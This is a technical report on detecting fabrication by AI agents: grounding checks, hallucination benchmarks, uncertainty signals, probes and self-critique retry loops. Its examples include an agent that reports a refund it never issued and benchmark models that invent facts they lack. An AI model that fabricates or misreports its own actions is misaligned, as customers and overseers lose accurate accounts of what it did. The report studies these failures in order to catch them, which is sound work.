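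Commercial grounding checks also limit input length. The one from Amazon Web Services (AWS) accepts up to 100,000 characters of evidence, 1,000 of the user's query and 5,000 of the response. The agent's closing message will usually fit, but a long trajectory full of JSON may not. Software then has to select the relevant tool results, and if it leaves out the one that supports a true claim, that claim will look unsupported. LLM judges can take longer inputs but do worse on them, as the AgentHallu results below illustrate.

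A checker that looks only for stated facts can also mark correct arithmetic as unsupported. If the customer returns two bottles at $54.04 each, the correct refund is $108.08, but the checker will flag that total if it doesn't appear in any lookup result. AWS warns of this in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, which describes two versions of its check. The "Classic" version lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, while the "Standard" version allows for reasoning.

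LLM judges can at least do the multiplication needed to check a refund total. When Liu and colleagues asked models to find the step where a trajectory went wrong, the best result in any subject was 56%, on mathematics problems. Those were mainly competition problems, not refund totals, and the test didn't compare the models with trained classifiers. For a simple sum, code that recalculates the total is more dependable than an LLM judge or a trained classifier.

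### Two commercial checks

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that takes an answer and up to 200 "facts", which are reference texts of up to 10,000 characters each. An agent's tool results could serve as the facts. The service returns citations for the supported claims and a score from 0 to 1 that is roughly the share of claims the facts support. On request, it also scores each claim separately.

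The service treats each sentence as one claim and requires support for all of it. In Google's example, an answer's first sentence correctly names the director of *Titanic*, and its second says the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The second sentence gets no citation, even though Winslet was in the film, and the answer scores 0.54. The service exempts sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Here is what I found."

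Developers can also label a fact with its source. If a developer names Wikipedia as the source for the fact that Toronto is the capital of Ontario, the service accepts a claim that attributes the fact to Wikipedia, but gives less support to one that attributes it to the government of Ontario. These labels are useful for checking agents, which may attribute a customer's statement to the company's records.

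The AWS check gives each response two scores, one for grounding and one for relevance to the user's question. The company sets a minimum for each, and the software can block or record a response that scores below it. In AWS's banking example, the source gives a charge of 23.99% for late credit-card payments. An answer that gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge counts as ungrounded, because the figure belongs to a different fee. A false refund report can have the same fault, because the $54.04 in the message appears in the order as the price the customer paid.

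AWS applies the Classic version of the check by default, but that version doesn't support conversational uses such as customer-service agents. If a developer chooses the Standard version and later updates the settings without naming it, the check switches back to Classic.

Neither company's documentation gives miss rates or false-alarm rates. A company can measure these on its own messages, and public benchmarks give some idea of what to expect.

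### Checking the final message

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tests how well checkers find errors that agents make after a tool has returned its result. Its dataset, based on a public collection of conversations with tool calls called ToolACE, has 48,741 examples, including 11,606 kept for testing. Each example has one of five labels, shown here with versions of the refund conversation.

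| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer is faithful and complete | "You paid $54.04" |
| Answer mismatch | The answer contradicts the tool result | "You paid $45.04" |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds something unsupported | "The bottle is dishwasher-safe" |
| Undergeneration | The answer omits something the customer needed | No mention that the shop has already refunded $20 |
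| Missing tool | The answer refers to an action that no available tool can perform | "Shall I book a courier for you?" |

Ivanov and colleagues created most of the errors through controlled edits. To produce a mismatch, they usually changed values in the tool result and left the answer unchanged, so that a correct answer became wrong. To produce an overgeneration, they could delete a field that the answer relied on. They also collected natural errors from four small models. They then had three LLM judges review the test examples and kept those whose labels at least two judges confirmed. Human annotators agreed with between 90% and 97% of the labels in each category.

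The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found and reach 100 only if both are perfect. A checker got credit for finding the faulty words only if the passage it marked closely overlapped the labelled one.

| Checker | Finding the faulty words | Finding contradicted values only | Classifying the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 79.0 | 71.8 | 95.4 |
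| ModernBERT-large, trained on ToolHACE | 64.7 | 59.3 | 93.6 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 67.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8 | 51.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 44.3 | 22.1 | 72.0 |
| ModernBERT-large, trained on RAGTruth | 44.2 | 10.7 | 60.3 |

A small model trained on the right kind of data beat much larger models that were only prompted. But training on RAGTruth transferred poorly, especially for values that the evidence contradicted, such as a wrong price, even though RAGTruth includes some structured data. The poor transfer matters for a company that applies an off-the-shelf grounding classifier to tool results.

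The score of 95.4 for classifying messages probably overstates how well the trained model would do elsewhere. Ivanov and colleagues created the errors in the training and test data by the same methods, so the model could learn patterns specific to those methods along with the signs of fabrication. It also learned the dataset's conventions. For example, an unrequested offer of further help can count as an error, though a prompted model might reasonably regard it as politeness.

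ToolHACE is also less informative about false reports of actions. Its missing-tool examples are mostly offers to do things the agent has no tool for. An agent that has a refund tool but reports a refund without using it makes a different and more serious error.

### Checking the whole trajectory

Checking is harder when the error could be anywhere in the agent's work. For HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues took real trajectories from five public collections and had three language models (Qwen3.5, GLM 4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick) insert errors into them. Each altered trajectory has one original error (a planning, tool-use or perception hallucination), and the models rewrote the later steps to be consistent with it.

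In one example, a database returned an author's identifying number as 5 and the altered agent reported it as 8. In a subtler example, the altered agent was looking for a film by an Australian actor, assumed that local actors mostly appear in local productions, and planned its search accordingly. The three models scored every altered trajectory for quality, and the dataset includes only those that all three rated highly.

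Qiu and colleagues then asked 14 models whether each trajectory in a test set contained a hallucination. Half of the trajectories did, so guessing would score 50%. A model could also answer "uncertain" for half a point, but the models rarely gave that answer on trajectories.

| Model | English trajectories | Chinese trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 64.6% |
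| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 49.9% |

In English, the best model was less than two points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024. In Chinese, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better than chance. The Chinese trajectories are not translations of the English ones and come partly from different collections, so language alone may not explain the gap.

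The models' main problem was false alarms. On average, they caught about 80% of the faulty trajectories, but their overall accuracy averaged only about 68% in English and 51% in Chinese. In a balanced test, those figures imply that they also flagged about half of the sound trajectories, or more. If a checker caught 80% of the 100 faulty messages among the first section's 1,000 closing messages and flagged half of the sound ones, it would raise 530 flags, of which only 80 (15%) would be correct.

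Planning errors were the hardest for the models to detect, at 73%, compared with 82% for tool-use errors and 84% for perception errors. An invented premise, such as the customer's premium membership, can look like ordinary reasoning, whereas a misread price conflicts with a specific tool result.

Checking facts in ordinary text was easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 85% of English passages correctly in the part of HaluCheck that alters details in encyclopedia articles and in answers to factual questions. Qiu and colleagues tested five Qwen3 models with web search, which improved their results on such passages. Web search can't be used to check most claims about company records, such as what a customer paid for a bottle.

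AgentHallu uses errors that agents made on their own. Liu and colleagues ran seven kinds of agent, built mainly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on questions with known answers. The benchmark contains 693 trajectories, 443 with a hallucination and 250 without. GPT-5, the best of 13 models, classified 70.6% of them correctly, which is not much better than the 63.9% a checker would get by flagging every trajectory.

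### Finding the step where the error began

If a checker can identify the first faulty step, the agent can resume from there instead of starting again, and an engineer can see what to fix. Finding that step is much harder than noticing that something is wrong. With Liu and colleagues' standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 41.1%, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. People found the task difficult too. The ten annotators initially agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

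Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models found the right step for 11.6% of them on average, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 19.4%. These errors include calls with wrong arguments, calls to the wrong tool and required calls that the agent never made. Detecting a missing call requires knowing what should have happened at that point. Liu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to track how each call changes the state of the system.

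GPT-5 located the faulty step in 40.3% of trajectories with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Presenting the trajectory one step at a time raised the overall rate from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens. It also made GPT-5 slightly worse at judging whether a trajectory contained a hallucination at all. A company could therefore give the judge the whole trajectory first, and go through it step by step only if the judge flags a hallucination.

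The location scores on HaluCheck are higher. For English trajectories, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the first faulty step 76.2% of the time. But Qiu and colleagues calculated this score only for faulty trajectories that the model had already flagged, whereas Liu and colleagues counted all faulty trajectories. Scores calculated only on flagged trajectories can be misleading. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the best location score in Chinese, 68.1%, although it judged fewer than half of the Chinese trajectories correctly.

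### Learning from planted errors

Planted errors are convenient because researchers know where they are. Natural errors are rarer, and people have to find and label them. But a checker trained on planted errors may not learn to recognise natural ones.

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on HaluCheck examples that were not in its test set. Both models improved on the HaluCheck test. On other datasets, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on agent trajectories, which were tested with AgentHallu. Qiu and colleagues attribute the decline to differences in the types of error and the complexity of the context. Together with the poor transfer from RAGTruth to ToolHACE, this suggests that a company should train a checker on examples from its own agents, or at least test it on them.

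Planted errors can also leave accidental clues. In an early version of ToolHACE, 99% of the missing-tool examples ended with a sentence that began "Would you like", so a checker could have identified them without reading the tool result. Answers with unsupported additions were longer than sound ones, and answers with omissions were shorter. Ivanov and colleagues found and corrected these patterns, partly by adding sound examples with the same wording or length. Other patterns may remain unnoticed.

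Some of the errors planted in HaluCheck's trajectories aren't errors. Human reviewers checked a sample and judged 92% of the alterations valid in English and 84% in Chinese. A checker is penalised for correctly finding nothing wrong with an invalid alteration, so incorrect labels may explain part of the poor Chinese result.

HaluCheck's accuracy scores are also doubtful predictors of how well a model will detect natural errors. Qiu and colleagues also ran all 14 models on AgentHallu, which contains natural errors. The share of faulty trajectories that a model caught was strongly correlated between the two benchmarks (0.87), so models that caught many planted errors also tended to catch many natural ones. For overall accuracy, which also reflects false alarms, the correlation was only 0.17 and not statistically significant. A company that chooses the most accurate model on planted errors therefore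 has little reason to expect it to be the most accurate on natural ones.

### Judging a single action

MIRAGE-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, measures how often agents fabricate in situations likely to prompt fabrication. The researchers ran agents in simulated workplaces, websites and other settings, and looked for points where agents tended to go wrong. They saved everything the agent could see at each point, and used a model to create variations on some of these situations. They then gave the saved situations to other models and asked for the next action, so every model faced the same decision, which is hard to arrange when agents work freely.

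In one situation, an agent has asked a colleague for a meeting's attendee list. The colleague asks which department organised the meeting, but the agent's records don't contain the answer. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the Engineering department. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised that the answer was missing and asked the user.

The models fabricated in between 29% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 44% (Llama 3.1 70B) of the situations, excluding two DeepSeek models that couldn't process every situation. The rates were particularly high when the user asked for something impossible, such as filling in a field that didn't exist. GPT-4o fabricated in 59% of those cases. Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected situations that cause trouble, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents fabricate in normal work.

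An LLM judge, o4-mini, decided whether each action was faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. On a sample of 160, it agreed with human labels 75.6% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each agreed 76.9% of the time. The judges' instructions described the trap in each situation, which is information a checker in a company wouldn't have. Since the judges were wrong about a quarter of the time, small differences between the tested models' fabrication rates aren't very meaningful.

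### Why the benchmarks disagree

| Benchmark | Origin of the errors | What counts as an error | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluCheck | Planted in real trajectories | A conflict with the request, the tools or earlier steps | Best models judge 72.4% of English and 64.6% of Chinese trajectories correctly |
| ToolHACE | Mostly planted | A final message that doesn't match the tool results | F1 of 79.0 for finding faulty words, after training on similar errors |
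| AgentHallu | Natural | A wrong final answer | Best models judge 70.6% of trajectories correctly and find 41.1% of first faulty steps |
| MIRAGE-Bench | Natural, some with edited surroundings | An action that conflicts with the instructions, the history or the screen | Models fabricate in 29% to 44% of situations |

The same model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were almost equally accurate in judging HaluCheck's English trajectories, at 70.6% and 70.7%, but on AgentHallu Llama's accuracy fell to 43.6% while GPT-5-mini's was 65.5%.

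Part of the explanation is how the researchers selected their examples. Liu and colleagues had four LLM judges assess each candidate trajectory and discarded those on which all four agreed. This removed the easy cases and made AgentHallu harder than an ordinary sample of agents' work. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both judges and tested models, so the selection may have lowered their scores in particular. By contrast, Ivanov and colleagues kept the test examples whose labels most of their judges confirmed, which tends to remove ambiguous cases.

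The amount of material to check also varies. On ToolHACE, a checker compares one message with the tool results behind it and can assume the agent called the right tool. On HaluCheck and AgentHallu, it has to consider every step.

How a benchmark defines an error may matter most. AgentHallu counts a trajectory as hallucinated if the final answer is wrong. Its categories include agents that retrieve incorrect information and agents that repeat a user's mistake. In either case, a checker that compared the answer with the trajectory could find every claim supported, and AgentHallu would count that verdict as a miss. Companies will learn more from ToolHACE about whether their agents report tool results faithfully, and more from AgentHallu about whether the agents' conclusions are right.

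None of the four benchmarks includes the strongest models now on sale, which may be better checkers than those tested.

### Claims grounded in a false source

Even a perfect comparison with the evidence can't show that the evidence is true, so it would miss the clerk's mistyped price or a failed call that looks successful.

A company can reduce this risk by deciding which parts of the trajectory count as evidence. If a customer writes that a manager has approved a refund, a checker that uses the whole conversation as its source will count that message as support when the agent repeats the claim. The agent's earlier messages are also unsuitable as evidence. If the agent has written that the customer is a premium member, a checker that accepts this as evidence will approve every later claim that relies on it. The AWS check combines all the sources it receives, so the developer has to leave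 out unreliable text beforehand.

For important facts, the checker can also consult a second source, such as the bank's record of the card payment. Comparing the two sources would not reveal the error if the shop's software had copied both figures from the same mistyped entry.

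## Can fabrication be detected from the model's own uncertainty?

Sometimes a checker has no evidence to compare a claim with, because the tool hasn't run yet or because the agent answered from memory instead of from a document. A company can still look for signs that the model was guessing.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. If the model has learned a fact well, most of the probability tends to fall on one answer. If it is guessing, the probability is spread across several answers, and repeating the question will produce different answers.

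Anyone who can use the model can ask it the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. Reading the token probabilities requires the company that provides the model to release them. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, are normally available only to someone who runs the model on their own machines.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed a check that needs only text:

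1. The model writes its answer.
2. It answers the same question 20 more times at a higher temperature.
3. For each sentence of the original answer, a language model reads one of the new answers and decides whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. The average over the 20 new answers is the sentence's score.

If 15 of the 20 new answers don't support a sentence and five do, its score is 0.75, which suggests that the model made it up.

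Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia passages, mostly about people. Human readers found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. On a measure that averages precision over all cut-offs, SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities and 73.0 for guessing. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence with 20 extra passages, so checking a passage of average length (eight sentences) takes about 160 comparisons. A small entailment classifier did the comparisons almost as well (92.5) with much less computation.

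The method also worked less well than checking against real evidence. When the checker compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples, the correlation between its scores for whole passages and the human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings. Their method samples several answers, usually ten, and sorts them into clusters. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "two years" and "24 months" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is then

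SE = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of the answers in cluster *k*. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities, but simply counting them works about as well and needs only the text.

Suppose a customer asks how long the manufacturer guarantees the steel bottle, and the agent answers without looking it up. Of ten sampled answers, six say two years, three say one year and one says five years. The entropy is

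−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

If all ten answers differed, the entropy would be at its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. But suppose the guarantee lasts one year and all ten answers say two. They form a single cluster with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random choices made in sampling. They acknowledge that it is not meant to find errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

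In tests published in *Nature*, semantic entropy achieved an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated over exact wordings. The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now old. The researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers in order to provoke more errors, so the models had to answer from memory, unlike an agent that has just read a tool result.

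The score also depends on how the answers are clustered. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the full date on which a television service was launched and others gave only the year. The method put the two kinds in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer. *Position* (2026) notes more generally that bad clustering can split one consistent belief into several groups and inflate the uncertainty.

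### Semantic entropy on newer models

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy and rival methods at the bank BNY, using four models that included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The table gives some of the AUROCs for GPT-5.4. The middle column shows a variant of semantic entropy that measures how similar the answers are without sorting them into clusters. The last column shows a score that, for this model, reflects how much the average token probability varied between sampled answers.

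| Task | Semantic entropy | Similarity without clusters | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Financial texts with easily confused names | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Questions on long regulatory filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
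| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy did no better than guessing on four of the seven tasks, usually because all the answers fell into one cluster. This happened for 39% of the questions that produced a hallucination in the ambiguous set and 99% of those in the set of financial texts.

Some of the failure probably comes from the clustering, not the model. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, without testing for entailment. Two cheque amounts that differ by one digit can therefore end up in the same group. The variant without clusters used the same similarities and reached 0.77 on cheques, so the answers evidently did differ. A company that checks prices or order numbers should compare the values themselves.

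No method performed best on every task. On each task, the leading method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method, so the ranking could change with more data.

### Token probabilities

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, whereas the model already computes token probabilities when it writes a single answer. The simplest score based on these probabilities is the sequence likelihood, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

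Suppose a refund call is 40 tokens long, and the model gave every token a probability close to 1 except two in the item number, which got 0.7 and 0.9. The sequence likelihood is about 0.63, a sign that the agent may have picked the wrong item. The geometric mean over the tokens would hide the problem because it is 0.99.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty scores on single tool calls by eight small open models. Sequence likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.76 and semantic entropy 0.72, although semantic entropy used ten samples and sequence likelihood only one.

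Researchers tried to improve semantic entropy by adapting the clustering to tool calls. Testing for entailment worked badly, because a tool call isn't a sentence that can be true or false. Requiring identical text was too strict, because two calls can list the same arguments in different orders. So they parsed each call into its function, arguments and values, and clustered calls that matched on all three. That raised the AUROC to 0.74.

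Resampling added little because the models rarely changed their calls. The prompt lists the available tools and the format is fixed, so calls can vary less than ordinary text. The average token probability was 0.97 in tool calls and 0.71 in answers to general questions. In one faulty call, Qwen2.5-7B added a year that the request didn't need. The sampled calls all contained the same mistake and differed only in punctuation. The token that began the extra argument had a slightly lower probability, which sequence likelihood can detect.

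When Ye and colleagues drew 30 samples or raised the temperature, semantic entropy caught up on requests that the available tools could satisfy. It still lagged when the tests included requests for which the right response was to make no tool call.

An AUROC of 0.76 is useful but far from sufficient. On requests that needed several calls and came with irrelevant tools, holding back the 30% of outputs with the lowest likelihood raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. The likelihood score counted only tokens that affect a call's meaning, though this made little difference to the ranking. If a company did the same, 14% of the outputs it let through would still be wrong.

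Companies that sell access to closed models often withhold token probabilities or release only some of them. Pawar and colleagues could get the probability of GPT-5.4's chosen token but not of its alternatives, so they could not measure how close the runner-up was. One workaround is to feed the text to an open model and use that model's probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the open model's uncertainty, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. When Manakul and colleagues tried this workaround, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.36, using LLaMA-30B, compared with 0.58 using GPT-3's own probabilities.

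### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, researchers typically run the model on many examples, save the activations, label each output as right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the label. The probe can then score new outputs as the model writes them, with almost no extra computation.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, one of which consists of tool calls. These are some of the AUROCs on the tool calls:

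| Method | Access needed | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (a version that measures similarity) | Text | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity (sequence likelihood adjusted for length) | Token probabilities | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| SAPLMA (a probe trained on labelled outputs) | Activations | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CCS (a method that uses no labels) | Activations | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

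The best probes clearly beat every other method, while semantic entropy reached only 0.60 and 0.63 on the two Llama models. But access to activations doesn't guarantee a good result, since CCS did close to no better than guessing. SAPLMA also had the advantage of training on examples from the same dataset. On summaries of news articles, its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, built a probe at Amazon for tool calls. They took conversations from a public dataset, removed the correct tool call from each and had a model generate a replacement. A call counted as hallucinated if the function or any argument differed from the original. The probe used the model's final-layer activations at the start of the function name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. If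 it classified a call as likely to be wrong, software could block the call before it ran.

For comparison, they ran the agent three times on each request and flagged calls that differed between runs. Recall in this table is the share of hallucinated calls each method caught.

| Model | Probe: precision | Probe: recall | Resampling: precision | Resampling: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
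| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

Healy and colleagues base their conclusion that the probe has higher recall on averages over hallucinated and correct calls. On hallucinated calls alone, resampling caught more than the probe for two of the three models. The probe caught more of Qwen's, but two-thirds of the calls it flagged were correct. Its accuracy on Qwen was 74%, below the 83% that a checker would have scored by approving every call.

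Even these figures may overstate the probe's performance. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing, but the results for GPT-OSS and Llama cover all 2,411 calls in the dataset, so they may include calls used to train the probe. The reported accuracies also imply that, for Llama and Qwen, resampling and the probe were tested on different mixes of calls, so the comparison is rough.

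The five agents also handled a narrow set of tasks, such as calculating loan payments, body mass index, carbon footprints and discounts, where there is usually one correct call. This helps both resampling and the probe, so the results are weak evidence of how either would perform with a customer-service agent that has to choose between two orders. The strongest argument for the probe is that it needs no extra calls to the model. But a company can use one only if it can read the model's activations, and Healy and colleagues had to train a separate probe for each model.

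### From single calls to whole trajectories

An agent makes many decisions in a task, so sampling several outputs for each one multiplies the computation. With ten samples at each of 20 steps, the model writes 200 outputs instead of 20. The software also needs a way to combine the scores from the 20 steps into one.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested several ways of scoring a model's uncertainty on four sets of tool-use tasks, including those of τ²-bench. The results for token probabilities depended heavily on the method. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, sequence likelihood had an AUROC of 0.23 when taken from the first turn and 0.73 when averaged over all turns. For GPT-4o-mini on the same tasks, the first turn gave 0.61 and the average 0.38. The margins of error are wide, but a company can't assume without testing that a formula that works for one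 model will work for another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which tested four models, likewise found that choices in the test procedure can change the conclusion.

Comparing whole trajectories was often the best approach. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times and measured how often the agent used the same set of tools, or had an LLM judge decide whether two runs reached the same outcome. Comparing only the closing messages leaves out the actions, which usually determine whether the task succeeded. For example, an agent that writes "your refund is on its way" in every run would be rated perfectly consistent by that comparison, even if it never called the refund tool.

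Running a task four times is possible in a test environment with a simulated customer but much harder in live service, where the customer would have to repeat the conversation and each run could issue another refund. The practical alternative is to resample only the next tool call from the same point in the trajectory, without executing the call.

Uncertainty in the middle of a long task is also a poor guide to how the task will end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on research questions that could take up to 80 tool calls. They left out closed models because they could not get the token probabilities. Halfway through a task, no signal they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At the end, the best signal, the confidence the model stated in words, reached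 0.85.

The paper attributes the weak early signals to changes of direction. In one set of questions, the agent abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of the trajectories, and the average was 8.5 times. Low confidence in a search that the agent later drops is weak evidence about the final answer. In the paper's experiments, letting the agent finish and then restarting if its confidence was low worked better than intervening partway through. A restart is harmless for a web search, but it comes too late if the agent has already refunded the wrong item.

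### Errors that never vary

The most serious objection to all these methods is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as in the example of the ten identical answers about the guarantee. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They asked four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) questions about trivia and science, and sampled 15 further answers to each. They counted an error as consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. The table shows the range of AUROCs across models and subjects.

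| Method | Errors that varied | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe, trained on the same subject | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other subject | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the method can rank the errors as more reliable than correct answers, which explains the values below 0.5. The other methods' results are more informative. Token probabilities were little better than guessing, so the models assigned many of these wrong answers about as much probability as right ones. Probes did best but still lost accuracy. Adding a probe on a second model's activations helped, and a later section covers checkers from other families.

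In model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models got larger. The number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the total. If newer models follow the same pattern, semantic entropy will become less useful as models improve, which would fit the weak results for GPT-5.4.

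An agent's samples can also agree on an error because they all start from the same trajectory, which may already contain a mistake. If the clerk mistyped the bottle's price as $54.04, ten samples will probably all copy it.

### Combining uncertainty with other checks

Detection methods can combine several uncertainty signals. Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on both the spread of the answers and the token probabilities. It had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 11 of 26 combinations of model and task, and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. However, it needs labelled examples from each task. For GPT-5.4, simpler scores that needed no such training led or tied on six of the seven tasks.

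Combining signals helps only if they fail on different errors. Token probabilities can expose an error that every sample repeats, but not reliably. Depending on the task, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers whose samples all fell into one cluster had lower token uncertainty than a typical sound answer. In the research tasks Li and colleagues tested, classifiers that combined five signals never beat the model's stated confidence alone. All five signals came from the same model, so they could easily miss the same errors.

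Checks against rules and records are a better complement to uncertainty signals because they miss different errors. A refund call for the wrong item in the right order passes every rule on schemas and identifiers, but if the model assigned similar probabilities to the two items, the sequence likelihood may be low enough to hold the call. Conversely, when a model confidently reports a refund that never happened, uncertainty signals may show nothing unusual, but a search of the log finds no refund call. None of these studies measures how many more errors an agent's checks would catch with both kinds in place. Until one does, it makes sense to look more closely at outputs with high uncertainty and still check the log when uncertainty is low.

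## What does a self-critique score measure?

A company can ask a model to score its own output instead of looking for signs that the model was guessing. These self-critique scores are popular because they require no second model or labelled examples. They come in four common forms.

| Form | What the prompt requests | What the software uses |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | "True" or "False" | The probability the model gives to "True" |
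| Stated percentage | A number from 0 to 100 | The number |
| Rubric grade | A grade such as 1 to 5, with a description of each | The grade |
| Critique and grade | A list of faults, then a grade | The grade, and the critique if the agent tries again |

P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a question and its own proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. Before a model picks its next word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each candidate. If *t* is the logit for "True" and *f* the logit for "False", then

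P(True) = eᵗ / (eᵗ + eᶠ).

With *t* = 2.0 and *f* = 0.6, P(True) is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.82), or about 0.80. P(True) differs from the likelihood of the answer itself, which drops when the same fact can be worded in many ways. Both require token probabilities, which are often unavailable for closed models.

The other forms of score need only the model's text output. The model writes a percentage such as "90%" the same way it writes any other word, and nothing guarantees that 90% of the outputs it scores at 90% are right. The success rate for a rubric grade of 4 is unknown until someone counts how many outputs with that grade were sound. If the model writes a critique first, the faults it lists can influence the grade.

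### A score in a retry loop

Suppose the refund agent has looked up order W2890441, has not called the refund tool, and has drafted a message that says $54.04 is on its way. The software around the agent could handle the draft as follows:

1. It sends the model the customer's request, the tool calls and results, and the draft, with the prompt: "List every statement that the tool results do not support. Then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that this reply is correct and complete."
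2. The model writes that there is no refund call in the record, and gives a score of 35.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold of 80 and holds the message.
4. It adds the critique to the agent's context and tells the agent to try again.
5. The agent calls the refund tool, receives a confirmation and writes a new draft. The new draft scores 93, and the software sends it.
6. If two retries fail, the software passes the case to a person.

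The loop fails if the model gives the false draft a 90 because it reads well. It can also do damage if the model gives a sound draft a 60, because the agent has already paid the refund and may pay it again on the retry. A retry should rewrite only the message, unless the log shows that the action never happened.

### Three separate claims

A company that runs this loop assumes that sound drafts get higher scores than faulty ones, that about 80% of drafts with a score of 80 are sound, and that the second draft is better than the first. These are claims about ranking, calibration and revision, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

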